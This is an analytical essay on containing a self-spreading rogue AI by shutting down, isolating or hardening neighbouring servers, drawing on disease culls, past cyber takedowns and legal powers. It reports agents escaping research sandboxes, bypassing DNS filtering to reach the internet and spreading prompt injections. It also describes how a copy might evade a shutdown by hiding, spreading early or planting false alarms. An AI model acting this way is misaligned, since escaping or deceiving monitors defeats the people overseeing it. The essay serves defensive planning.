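Some defences work without guessing the copy's next method. A cancelled password is useless however the copy obtained it, and a limit on outgoing traffic applies however the copy got in. If replacing credentials and limiting traffic together stopped half of all remaining spread, R would fall from 1.56 to 0.78 for a copy with two methods. For a copy with three, R would be almost exactly 1. These general measures could therefore make up for a weak patch against a copy with two methods, but might not against a copy with three.

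Some traffic limits also stop fewer attacks than they seem to. After the first Shai-Hulud attack, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) recommended blocking connections to webhook.site, a website that receives data. ChainDrop sent its stolen data to GitHub, which many software companies can't block without stopping work. A list of forbidden destinations has the same weakness as a patch, because the attacker can choose a destination that isn't on it. Allowing only approved destinations is safer, but that list would often have to include GitHub.

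Hardening also benefits hosts that the copy would never have reached. In the invented ring of 200 hosts from nearby address ranges, 194 were healthy. Shutting those down would gain their owners nothing if the copy was never going to reach them, but patching them would still protect them from other attackers. A ring for patches and fresh keys can therefore be much wider than a ring for shutdowns, and mistakes about which hosts belong in it matter less. Brief isolation is the exception, since it leaves a healthy host no safer after its release.

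## Shutting down the neighbours

Shutting down a neighbour, unlike patching it, stops any copy already running on it, including one that a scan would miss. But the owner can't use the host until it restarts, and a copy on its disk may then run again.

### What a copy loses at each level

Responders can shut down a single host, a network segment (a group of hosts behind a common firewall), an account or an entire provider. The likely effects in the table are inferences from how networks generally work.

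| Level | Who can act | What a copy there loses | How long the loss lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The owner, or the provider that rents it out | Its computing power and whatever it held in memory | Until someone restarts the host |
| Network segment | The network's administrator | Contact with everything outside | While the block stays in place |
| Account | The account holder or the provider | Rented servers, permissions and any model it used through the account | Permanently, unless the copy has another account |
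| Provider | The provider, the companies that connect it to the internet, or a government with the legal power | Every host and account there | Until the copy finds another provider, or this one reconnects |

Switching off a host erases its memory, where investigators might have found the copy's instructions or the stolen keys it was using. If they want that evidence, they should disconnect the host first and switch it off later.

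Isolating a segment works best against an agent that relies on an outside provider's model, because the agent can do very little once it is cut off from that model. A copy with its own weights can keep running behind the firewall and spread to the other hosts there. Unless the administrator also cuts the hosts off from each other, one infected host among 30 may become several before anyone inspects the segment.

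A developer can also disable a model without deleting it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the research prototype involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Nobody can run an encrypted model without the key, so a careless restart won't bring it back. Investigators can still study it. But this works only on files that the responders control.

### What to check before a restart

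*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which stops an AI system from operating freely, from threat neutralization, which removes it. Lifting containment before neutralising the threat would put responders roughly back where they started. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnostics until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

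Backups make this harder. Suppose a copy reaches a server on 1 March and investigators find it on 11 March. If the server makes a backup every night, all the backups since 1 March contain the copy, and restoring the last clean one loses about ten days of data. If the investigators wrongly conclude that the copy arrived on 4 March, they may restore the backup from 3 March and reinstall the copy.

It is safer to rebuild the operating system and programs from a trusted source and take only data from the backup, after checking that the data contains nothing that can run. The owner should then find and close the route the copy used, because another copy could enter even a clean host the same way. The owner should also install new keys and watch the host in isolation before reconnecting it.

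Restarting many hosts at once is risky. The invented ring of 200 nearby hosts contained six compromised ones. If a search has a 90% chance of finding each copy, it has a 47% chance of missing at least one. The owners could restart 20 hosts at a time and watch each group for two days before restarting the next, but the last group would wait almost three weeks.

A second search helps less if it misses the same things as the first. Axios describes tests of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI models, in which the system missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Those tests concerned an agent's behaviour, not files on a disk, but a disk scanner could have similar blind spots.

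### Orders to disconnect

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can order civilian federal agencies to take systems offline before anyone has shown that an intruder used them. It did so on 13 December 2020, after attackers hid a back door in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by SolarWinds. Emergency Directive 21-01 required agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately and report by noon the next day.

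SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed a tampered update. In February 2021 the White House said that the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6% of 18,000. Every tampered installation gave the attackers a way in, so this low percentage doesn't show that the order to disconnect the software was poorly targeted. The order resembles the culling of dangerous contacts more than the contiguous cull, since each agency had a known exposure.

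The directive also drew something like a ring around Orion by requiring agencies to treat the hosts that Orion monitored as compromised and rebuild them from trusted sources. This was a reasonable precaution because Orion is a hub of the kind described earlier, with access to large parts of a network. But disconnecting Orion also took away a tool that administrators used to monitor their networks.

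In 2024, CISA first tried hardening Ivanti's remote-access products. On 19 January it ordered agencies to apply temporary protections and run a tool that checks for tampering. Attackers found ways around both, and on 31 January CISA gave agencies about two days to disconnect the products. Before reconnecting one, an agency had to reset it to factory settings, install a fixed version and replace the keys and passwords stored on it.

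A month later, CISA reported that its researchers had kept control of an Ivanti device in a laboratory after a factory reset. Ivanti replied that the technique wouldn't work on customers' live systems and that it knew of no successful case. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to rely on a factory reset of a device that an attacker has controlled.

CISA was more selective in September 2025, when attackers were exploiting Cisco firewalls. Emergency Directive 25-03 required agencies to collect data from their devices first, then disconnect any with signs of compromise but leave them switched on. Agencies also had to permanently remove some older models because Cisco was about to stop supporting them. This selective disconnection was possible because the test took a day or two. A test for hidden infection would similarly have saved most of the herds in the invented cattle outbreak.

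None of these orders provides good evidence on how much spread a shutdown prevents. Agencies changed passwords, installed patches and searched for intruders at the same time, and CISA had no comparison group that stayed connected. The orders do show that a government can get its own agencies to disconnect equipment within days, but they didn't bind private companies, which own most of the hosts that a rogue copy might use.

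### OpenAI's September pause

In 2026, OpenAI twice halted AI work that had shown no sign of trouble. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for any work that involved executing code or using tools that could reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then built a more secure way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. Many workloads had still not resumed in August.

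The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into internet addresses. It used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using work on its most capable models.

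Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. Nothing had necessarily gone wrong in the other runs, but they might have had the same gap. Shared software and controls made them neighbours, even if no agent could move from one run to another.

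OpenAI detected the problem quickly but was slow to stop it. According to OpenAI, its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A rule OpenAI had announced in August required staff to pause such activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

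The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the pause lasted 11 days, which seems to count from the incident. The wider pause was probably shorter, since OpenAI stopped the affected run first.

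Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and that none gave agents a trivial way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement as an offline world with several layers of isolation.

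OpenAI decided never to resume the training run that had broken the rules and planned a new one with more safeguards, but it allowed the neighbouring runs to continue after the checks. This is a sensible way to handle a ring, because ending every run would have destroyed work that may have been harmless. It also helped that OpenAI owned all the systems and could tolerate the delay. ChatGPT and the public API kept running throughout, so the pause is weak evidence of whether a company would close a service its customers pay for.

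### McColo and Emotet

Closing a provider can have a large effect for a while. In 2008 McColo, a hosting company in California, housed servers that controlled several of the world's biggest spam botnets. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the Washington Post, gave evidence of this to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and they cut it off on 11 November. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two thirds almost immediately.

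The computers were still infected, but most could no longer get instructions. A few days later, McColo briefly regained a connection through another company. The operators of one botnet, Rustock, used those hours to direct their machines to new servers. Another botnet, Srizbi, had a built-in method for finding replacement control servers, and its operators regained control of it in late November. By March 2009, Google's email-security service measured about as much spam as before the shutdown.

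McColo's disconnection therefore gained about four months. It would have gained more if the owners of the infected computers had cleaned them in that time, but many presumably didn't know their computers were infected. The brief reconnection also did a lot of damage, which is a good reason to keep a shutdown in place until responders have dealt with the machines that depend on the closed servers.

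Police went further against Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries seized its control servers and redirected infected computers to their own servers. In April, a police update deleted Emotet from those computers. Emotet reappeared in November, when another botnet, TrickBot, started installing it. By March 2022, Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 infected machines since its return, compared with the 1.6 million that the US Justice Department had reported before the takedown.

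Emotet took longer to return than the spam did, and it returned at a smaller scale. Cleaning the infected machines probably helped, though two cases are too few to be sure that it caused the difference. Emotet returned through a neighbour, TrickBot, whose operators had worked closely with Emotet's for years and still had access to many computers.

Agents that get their inference from one provider are much like infected computers that receive commands from a central server. Cutting off the provider or the server disables them. But if a copy has its own weights, shutting down a provider removes only the hosts there.

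### The badger trial

A shutdown could also make things worse by changing how the surviving copies behave. The best-known evidence of such an effect comes from badgers, which carry bovine tuberculosis and can pass it to cattle. The British government ran a randomised trial of badger culling between 1998 and 2005.

Scientists chose 30 areas of about 100 square kilometres each, in parts of England with a lot of cattle tuberculosis, and grouped them into ten sets of three. They randomly assigned one area in each set to *proactive* culling, where teams killed badgers about once a year on all the land they could enter. Another area got *reactive* culling, where teams killed badgers only on and around farms with infected cattle. The third had no culling. Reactive culling was the closest to a ring strategy.

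Reactive culling seemed to backfire. Donnelly, Woodroffe and colleagues (2003) estimated that cattle herds in the reactive areas had 27% more tuberculosis outbreaks than herds in the areas without culling, and ministers stopped reactive culling that November. The trial's final report in 2007 put the increase at a little over 20%. Proactive culling reduced outbreaks by about 23% inside the culled areas but increased them by about 25% on land up to 2 kilometres outside.

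The researchers attribute this to a change in how badgers move. Badgers normally live in groups with stable territories, which limits how many other badgers and farms they visit. After a cull, the survivors range more widely and mix with new neighbours. This is *displacement*, in which removing some carriers sends others, and their infection, to new places. A small cull leaves many survivors close to its edge, so displacement can outweigh the benefit of having fewer badgers.

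The area of a cull matters for the same reason. The 2-kilometre band around a circular cull of 100 square kilometres covers about 83 square kilometres. If farms are equally dense in both areas, a 23% benefit inside and a 25% harm outside nearly cancel out. The band around a cull of 400 square kilometres covers only about 154, so if the percentages stay the same, the benefit is more than twice the harm.

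In *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle*, Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the trial's data on proactive culling and found no convincing effect. They object that the original analysis modelled the number of outbreaks in an unusual way and did not properly model the rate per herd. The trial had only ten pairs of areas, so choices like this can change the conclusion.

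Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024) responded with a two-part re-evaluation that tried many statistical models, and concluded that the original findings held up, both inside the culled areas and on neighbouring land. Woodroffe and Donnelly had worked on the trial. Torgerson and colleagues replied in 2025 that evidence for an effect of proactive culling was still lacking. The disagreement is mostly about which models are appropriate, so running more of them won't settle it on its own.

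This dispute bears only indirectly on the areas with reactive culling. Displacement was the explanation for the increases both there and around the proactive areas, so it becomes less convincing if the increase around the proactive areas wasn't real. More and colleagues (2007) also argued that there had been too little reactive culling, over too short a time, to blame it for the rise. Displacement after small culls is plausible and has some experimental support, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

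### From badgers to copies

Unlike the foot-and-mouth virus, surviving copies of a rogue AI could react to a cull in ways that change R. If the AI spreads with an R of 1.5 and a shutdown prevents half of its transmission, R should fall to 0.75 and the outbreak should shrink. But if the surviving copies respond by spreading 40% more than before, R is 1.05 and the outbreak keeps growing.

AI agents have already got around a partial shutdown. They turned OpenAI's package server back into a message board within days of its clean-up. They may have been looking for any route that worked, without knowing that staff had closed the old one. Whether they knew matters little for containment, because they were able to reuse the cleaned server either way.

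The idea that risk rises along the edge of the treated area also applies to computer networks, where the edge consists of network links. A segment with two outside connections has a short edge even if it contains a thousand hosts. Responders should therefore prefer boundaries that cross few links, and cut those links before shutting down hosts inside.

The comparison fails in other ways too. A cull leaves empty territory for surviving badgers to move into, but a copy can't move into a server that is switched off. A copy that hasn't noticed the shutdown also has no reason to change its behaviour. But unlike a badger, a copy might duplicate itself, read a public warning or prepare for a shutdown before it happens. Displacement could therefore be much weaker than in the trial for a simple copy and much stronger for a sophisticated one.

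### If an AI expects a shutdown

A capable system that expected a shutdown could spread before doing anything suspicious. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that warns of human extinction from AI, claims that a smarter-than-human AI would conceal its plans until it could escape, and that its operators might notice only when its code was already running elsewhere. As with a disease that spreads almost entirely before symptoms appear, a ring around the first detected copy would then be far too small.

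This depends on abilities that no one has shown in a system outside a laboratory. Experiments have shown some of the behaviours involved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists evidence of AI systems getting around shutdown mechanisms to finish a task, copying their weights to outside servers and changing their behaviour when they detect a test. But these behaviours appeared in different systems and settings, and the settings were often artificial. Hiding for months while spreading across well-monitored networks would be much harder.

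Dispersal could also happen through text. In September, OpenAI reported that it had produced self-replicating *prompt injections*, text that causes an AI agent to repeat it in its output, where it can affect other agents. This happened only in simulations, and OpenAI saw no effect on the outside world. A television commentator, quoting an unnamed laboratory leader, is the source of a rumour that the agents in the July attack left such text around the internet. OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. If agents ever did this, shutting down servers near them would do little about text already copied elsewhere.

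Another possibility is that a copy settles on hosts that people are reluctant to turn off. Shutting down a suspected host makes sense if

chance that it holds a copy × harm from leaving the copy there > cost of the shutdown.

If a surviving copy would do 100 units of harm, an ordinary web server whose shutdown would do 1 unit should go offline when there is more than a 1% chance that it holds a copy. For a hospital system whose shutdown would do 50 units of harm, the chance would have to exceed 50%. Copies would therefore tend to survive longer on systems whose shutdown does more harm, even if they got there by accident. The best remedy is to reduce that harm beforehand, for instance by giving the hospital a second system that works without the network.

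The same web page argues that companies are reluctant to switch off models that earn them money, and that they have explained away earlier warning signs. OpenAI paused twice despite substantial costs and delays, which is evidence against the broader claim that companies never stop. But it paused research, not the products it sells, so the pauses don't refute the narrower point about revenue.

A rogue AI, or a person who wants to cause disruption, could trigger false alarms by leaving misleading traces on healthy hosts. If each alert automatically shuts down a ring of 20 hosts, ten false alerts in separate places shut down 200. After a few such mistakes, responders might start to ignore real alerts, which could be worse than the shutdowns.

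OpenAI's 30-minute rule is somewhat exposed to this, because it favours a pause when staff are unsure. It is still a good rule for internal training, where a mistaken pause delays research. Shutting down a neighbour's server should probably require evidence from records that the suspected copy couldn't have altered, such as the provider's own logs. Automatic measures could cover one host for a short time, and a person would decide on anything larger.

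### Plans for a loss of control

Published plans for responding to a loss of control over an AI system focus much more on warning signs and broad emergency powers than on shutting down neighbouring machines. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They call for rapid, flexible containment but warn that it may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Their main recommendations don't specify which machines to shut down.

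The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 means that worrying behaviour has appeared only in research or controlled tests, and Level 5 means that control has fundamentally broken down. The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale because it began in a test but affected a real company. The scale doesn't assign a shutdown measure to each level, since the institute leaves concrete responses to later publications.

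Gruetzemacher gives the most detailed list of shutdowns, sorted into three classes. Class 0 covers closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, up to a single data centre. Class 1 includes dividing or shutting down networks and denying computing power, for example by closing a cloud region. Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher reserves this class for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently.

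The measures also depend on the cause. If several AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow, automatic *circuit breakers* can separate them, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. If a circuit breaker itself fails, it should disconnect the systems. Against a system that resists control, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they verified that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher considers automatic action generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much harm.

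A ring would fit between Class 0 and Class 1, where Gruetzemacher expects a gap. An incident too big for one data centre would probably involve many copies, so Gruetzemacher thinks closing just two or three data centres probably wouldn't be enough. That is reasonable if detection comes late, but if it comes early, a few linked hosts or accounts at several providers might be what needs closing, and the three classes don't describe that option.

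None of these proposals describes a ring around a detected copy. Gruetzemacher accepts action against healthy systems and warns that "indiscriminate infrastructure disruption may be necessary". But those systems would go offline because of their network, region or type of infrastructure, not because of a link to a known copy. This is closer to closing every farm in a county than to culling an infected farm's neighbours. It may also miss the rogue AI, since Gruetzemacher notes that a distributed system could be running on consumer devices that the authorities can't reach.

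Denying computing power would be easier if chips worked only with a valid licence. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed this for AI chips in 2024, according to Axios. In principle, an authority could then suspend the chips near a rogue copy without entering the buildings that house them. The existing technology would need better protection against tampering, countries would have to coordinate, and TV boxes and older graphics cards would presumably keep working without a licence.

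The proposal that comes closest to treating healthy neighbours is "digital vermin", an idea from the RAND researcher Vermeer that Gruetzemacher describes. These programs would spread quickly through computers and compete with a rogue AI for their resources. A healthy host would stay on but have less room for a copy to run, which is somewhat like thinning out the susceptible herds around an infected farm. Vermeer is unsure whether the programs could compete with a rogue AI, and releasing them would mean deliberately starting a second outbreak on other people's machines.

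## Collateral damage, legal authority and compensation

Shutting down a healthy server affects all its users, some of whom its owner may not know about. Responders also need a legal right to act against an owner who has done nothing wrong. Who pays for the outage matters too, because other owners may not report a rogue copy if they expect doing so to be expensive.

### How one shutdown reaches many people

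One physical server often runs virtual servers for several customers, so switching it off stops all of them. Blocking an internet address can affect far more customers. Many websites use a *content delivery network*, a company such as Cloudflare that passes traffic between sites and their visitors. Thousands of unrelated sites can then share an address, and the company tells them apart by the site name in each request. An internet provider that blocks the address cuts its subscribers off from all these sites.

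Services also depend on each other. A shop's website may rely on other companies for payments, pictures and logins. If one of those companies goes offline, the shop can stop selling even though its own server is running. A ring's precision is measured only in hosts, so it is a poor guide to how many people a shutdown would affect.

### Microsoft and No-IP

No-IP lets people reach a home computer or camera by a fixed name even when its internet address changes. Criminals used the service to control infected computers. Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, wrote in June 2014 that No-IP had not done enough about this despite numerous reports. Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for control of 23 No-IP domains. Millions of customers had fixed names ending in those domains. The court granted the request without No-IP knowing about the case.

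Microsoft took over the domains on 30 June. It had planned to block the malicious names and pass on all other traffic, but its servers failed to answer many legitimate requests. According to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014), nearly 5 million names stopped working, which cut off 1.8 million customers. Microsoft had listed about 22,000 names as abusive, roughly one for every 230 that stopped working.

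No-IP got its domains back on 2 and 3 July, and the last users were back online after nearly a week (Lemos, 2014, *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*). There seems to be no public estimate of the total losses, and one based on lost revenue would miss some of the harms No-IP (2014) described in a press release. One student's newly published app stopped working and got bad reviews, and a man could no longer use cameras to check on his elderly father.

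Microsoft later blamed a "technical error" and accepted that No-IP's operator had not knowingly helped the criminals. No-IP says that an email to its abuse team would have been enough. The outage happened because a filter failed under full load, so testing the filter on one domain before taking over the other 22 would have helped. DShield's *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* warned at the time that a similar justification could be used against cloud services, which also host malware alongside innocent customers.

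### Football piracy in Spain

Spanish internet providers have caused a much longer series of outages. In December 2024, a Barcelona court authorised them to block addresses that LaLiga, Spain's top football league, identifies as carrying pirated matches. LaLiga can update the list without returning to a judge. Tech Times' *Spain's Parliament Votes to Rein In LaLiga's Mass IP Blockades* (2026) reports that people whose sites are wrongly blocked have no mechanism for seeking redress.

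OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* measured how the blocking affected other websites between January and June 2026. OONI, a nonprofit that studies internet censorship, identified blocked addresses by comparing connections from Spain with connections from Frankfurt, then checked which of 9.2 million popular domains used those addresses. At least 554,507 domains, or about 6%, were affected at some point during matches, including sites of UNICEF, Amnesty International and the Australian Senate.

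Blocking 4 to 20 IP addresses for an hour often affected more than 400,000 domains. One address at Squarespace, a website host, accounted for 18,592 domains. At Amazon, 4,286 blocked addresses affected only 11,647 domains, fewer than three each, because Amazon usually gives customers their own addresses. Responders to a rogue copy could avoid much of the damage by checking how many sites share an address before blocking it.

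OONI thinks the true number is higher because it could test only some of the blocked addresses, but many of the affected sites probably had few visitors in Spain during a match. Coinerella's *First, You Got To Get Mad* also notes that Cloudflare, which has challenged the blocks, sponsored part of the research, though OONI says it worked independently.

Most internet providers lifted the blocks shortly after each match, so a typical outage lasted hours. According to Que.es' *Tebas ha perdido* (2026), site owners have declared losses of €1,825,762 to a campaign group, which has verified over €1.3 million by its own methods. When one entrepreneur launched a marketing campaign with a form hosted by another company, his customers saw a piracy notice instead of the form, which he felt made him look like a criminal. Tech Times describes a family whose app for monitoring a relative with dementia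 went offline because it shared a server with a blocked address.

Pirates can avoid the blocks by changing addresses. In May 2026, a court in Córdoba refused to fine NordVPN, which lets users route their traffic through other countries, for not blocking addresses on LaLiga's list. Xataka's *LaLiga quería multar a las VPN que no bloquearan IPs* (2026) quotes NordVPN as saying the addresses often changed within hours, so the lists were wrong by the time anyone could apply them. A list of addresses used by rogue copies could go out of date just as quickly, and an innocent customer might then be using a blocked address.

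A Spanish parliamentary committee voted in April 2026 to limit the blocking, but the blocking resumed with the new season. Camiña (2026), in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*, reports a peak of 550 addresses blocked at once on 15 August. Italy's anti-piracy system, Piracy Shield, has a similar problem. Prado and colleagues checked the blocked domains there one by one and confirmed more than 500 sites that had nothing to do with streaming. Most of the damage again came from blocking addresses.

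### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers running its software. No attacker was involved, so the outage is a fairly clean measure of the damage caused when many machines fail together. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. They included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals, and Gulf News (2026) cites the damage as a sign of how much of the world depends on a few providers.

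CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many of the machines needed to be repaired by hand. It took about ten days to get 99% of them back online. Responders who shut down a ring should expect the restart to take much longer than the shutdown, especially if the same few technicians have to inspect every host.

Parametrix, a company that analyses cloud outages for insurers, estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Divided among 8.5 million devices, that is about $635 each. The true average is higher, because many of the devices belonged to other organisations whose losses aren't counted. Losses also varied widely. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days and put its losses at around $500 million.

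Hospitals suffered harm that is hard to measure in money. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, examined 2,232 US hospitals and found signs of disruption at 759 of them. About a fifth of the affected services were used directly in patient care, such as access to medical records.

The update was meant to protect the machines, which shows that hardening can also do damage. Sending an untested emergency fix to every neighbour at once could do more damage than the rogue copy. Responders could try the fix on a few hosts first, as long as the copy spreads slowly enough to leave time.

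### When a shutdown is worth its cost

The earlier rule for shutting down a suspected host needs a small change for neighbours, because a shutdown can prevent spread through a host that holds no copy yet. Responders should shut a neighbour down only if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the shutdown prevents further spread, L is the loss that this would avoid, and c is the cost of the outage to everyone it affects. If p is 2% and c is $50,000, then L must exceed $2.5 million.

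The shutdown can still be worthwhile because chains of infection can be long. If each compromised host causes $50,000 of damage, the shutdown breaks even with a 2% chance of preventing a chain of 50 infections, which is the average length when R is 0.98. If R is 0.5, a chain averages only two infections, and the shutdown isn't close to worthwhile.

The table applies the rule to an ordinary web server and a hospital system. All the numbers are invented.

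| Measure | p | c | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the web server | 2% | $50,000 | $2.5 million |
| Shut down the hospital system | 2% | $5 million | $250 million |
| Shut down the hospital system when it has a working backup | 2% | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Harden the web server | 2% | $500 | $25,000 |
| Harden the web server, half as effectively | 1% | $500 | $50,000 |

The hospital system is just as likely as the web server to spread the copy, but L has to be a hundred times as large to justify shutting the hospital system down. A backup like the one suggested earlier cuts the required L by 96%.

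Hardening costs less than a shutdown, so it is the better choice whenever it is as likely to stop the spread. For the web server, hardening that is only half as likely to work is still better when L is below $4.95 million. When L is $3 million, for example, it gains $29,500 on average, while a shutdown gains $10,000.

Applying the rule to one host at a time can be a mistake. Suppose a copy can reach a hospital's network through either of two servers. Shutting down both might protect the hospital, but shutting down only one achieves little because the copy can use the other, so p looks tiny for each server on its own. Responders should therefore also estimate p and c for groups of hosts.

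Usually p is the hardest to estimate, but the Spanish case shows that c can be hard to estimate too. According to OONI, Spanish clubs estimate that piracy costs them €600 million to €700 million a year. The blocks would only have to prevent about 0.3% of that to outweigh the losses site owners have declared. But both figures come from interested parties, and the declared losses leave out anyone who never contacted the campaign group. LaLiga also doesn't pay for those losses, so even a block with very little benefit can seem worthwhile to it. A company trying to contain its own rogue copy could have the same bias if the damage falls on other people's servers.

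### Killing healthy animals

In 2001, the Animal Health Act 1981 allowed British officials to kill animals that had foot-and-mouth disease, were suspected of having it or had been in contact with infected animals. It also covered any that appeared to the minister to have been "in any way exposed" to the disease. This wording clearly covered dangerous contacts, but it was less clear that it covered every herd on a neighbouring farm, including cattle kept indoors half a mile from the nearest infected animal.

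Some owners refused to let the slaughter teams in, and disputes over healthy animals went to court, as in the Winslade case. A court hearing protects an owner from a careless decision, but it takes time. The contiguous cull was supposed to happen within 48 hours, so the ministry could miss its deadline even if it eventually won in court.

Advisers who supported culling healthy animals disagreed about how much was justified. Neil Ferguson, whose models shaped the contiguous cull, said in Reuters' *UK accused of overkill in fight against foot-and-mouth* (2001) that his committee had not recommended much of the culling beyond infected and neighbouring farms. He thought that limiting the cull to those farms would have spared more than half of the animals. A law that leaves the choice to ministers therefore doesn't ensure that they follow their scientists' advice.

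The Animal Health Act 2002 widened ministers' powers, letting them order a slaughter if they think it will help prevent the spread of foot-and-mouth disease. The Act also made it easier for officials with a magistrate's warrant to enter a farm against its owner's wishes. Owners can still challenge a decision as unreasonable, but they can no longer win just by showing that their animals were never exposed.

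Computer law in Britain and the United States doesn't seem to have an equivalent. Responders can use contracts, warrants or orders to particular organisations, but these were designed for other purposes.

### What contracts and warrants allow

A cloud provider can often act fastest, because it already has a contract with the customer and doesn't need a court's permission. Amazon Web Services' standard agreement allows it to suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to anyone else. The customer still owes fees during the suspension and gets no credit for the lost service.

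That clause would probably cover a server that holds a copy or an account whose key a copy has stolen. It less clearly covers a healthy server that a copy might enter later, because the customer's own use may not pose any risk yet. Providers could remove this doubt with a clause on emergency shutdowns near a detected copy, though customers might reasonably demand a time limit or compensation in return. Even then, a contract only gives a provider power over its own customers, and several providers may run the servers near a rogue copy.

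With a warrant, police can delete malware from other people's computers. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a version of PlugX, malware used by hackers working for the Chinese government, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The French security company Sekoia had already taken control of an internet address that infected computers contacted for instructions. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and the FBI could have that command sent to infected computers in the United States when they contacted the address.

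The FBI tested the command beforehand to check that it didn't affect other functions or collect the owner's files. The FBI had nine warrants for the operation, the first from August 2024, and told owners about it through their internet providers.

This operation could not have treated healthy computers near infected ones, because a computer without PlugX would not have contacted the server or been able to carry out the command. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows one warrant to cover computers that have been "damaged without authorization" and are in five or more federal court districts. That part of the rule doesn't seem to cover a healthy computer, even one close to an infected one, because it has not been damaged.

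A warrant can still allow some hardening. In early 2024, the FBI removed malware from home and office routers that Russian military hackers were using, then changed the routers' firewall settings to block remote access. The owners could reverse the change. Because these routers were already infected, the operation was closer to treating patients than to vaccinating their contacts.

A rogue copy that rents a server with stolen money might not damage it in the legal sense, because the provider supplied the server willingly. Rule 41 also refers to investigations of computer crimes, and these crimes normally require someone to have acted knowingly. If nobody intended the copy to escape, prosecutors might have to argue about who committed the crime before using the rule. A court might well find a way around these difficulties in an emergency, but it would be better to settle them beforehand.

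PlugX also can't find another way into a computer while officials apply for a warrant. The United States began its operation almost a year after Sekoia took over the address. That delay mattered fairly little because the malware was old and its operators had apparently abandoned it, but it would be disastrous against a rogue AI whose copies doubled in number every 12 hours.

### Proposed emergency powers

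Several governments and legislators have proposed powers to act faster on AI systems and data centres, but as of late 2026 none seems to have enacted a power to shut down healthy servers because they are near a rogue copy. The disconnection orders described earlier bind only US federal agencies.

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced in July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after an incident such as a loss of control. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If it disobeyed, it could be fined up to $20 million a day.

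The bill covers only AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. It would therefore work best against agents that depend on a large provider's model. It would do little about a small open-weight model on someone's TV box, and it would not normally cover the owner of a neighbouring server.

One provision allows something like a ring. The secretary could order a company to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that poses a risk of an incident, which could in principle include accounts that share a key or a payment card with a compromised one. The company would have to notify affected users where practicable, but only the company could appeal under the bill. An innocent customer would have to persuade the company to appeal or find another legal route.

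The definition of an incident also leaves a gap, because it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so lawyers could dispute whether the secretary would have had any power to intervene.

British MPs have proposed a broader power. Their amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, hold regular exercises, and take steps to reduce the risk before reopening. The government had not endorsed the proposal.

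Closing a whole data centre would affect all its customers, so c could be enormous. The amendment offers some protection by requiring the government to give as much notice as possible and allowing the operator to challenge the decision in the High Court. But notice gives a copy time to spread. One compromise would be to isolate a few hosts immediately for a day or two and hold a hearing before closing anything larger.

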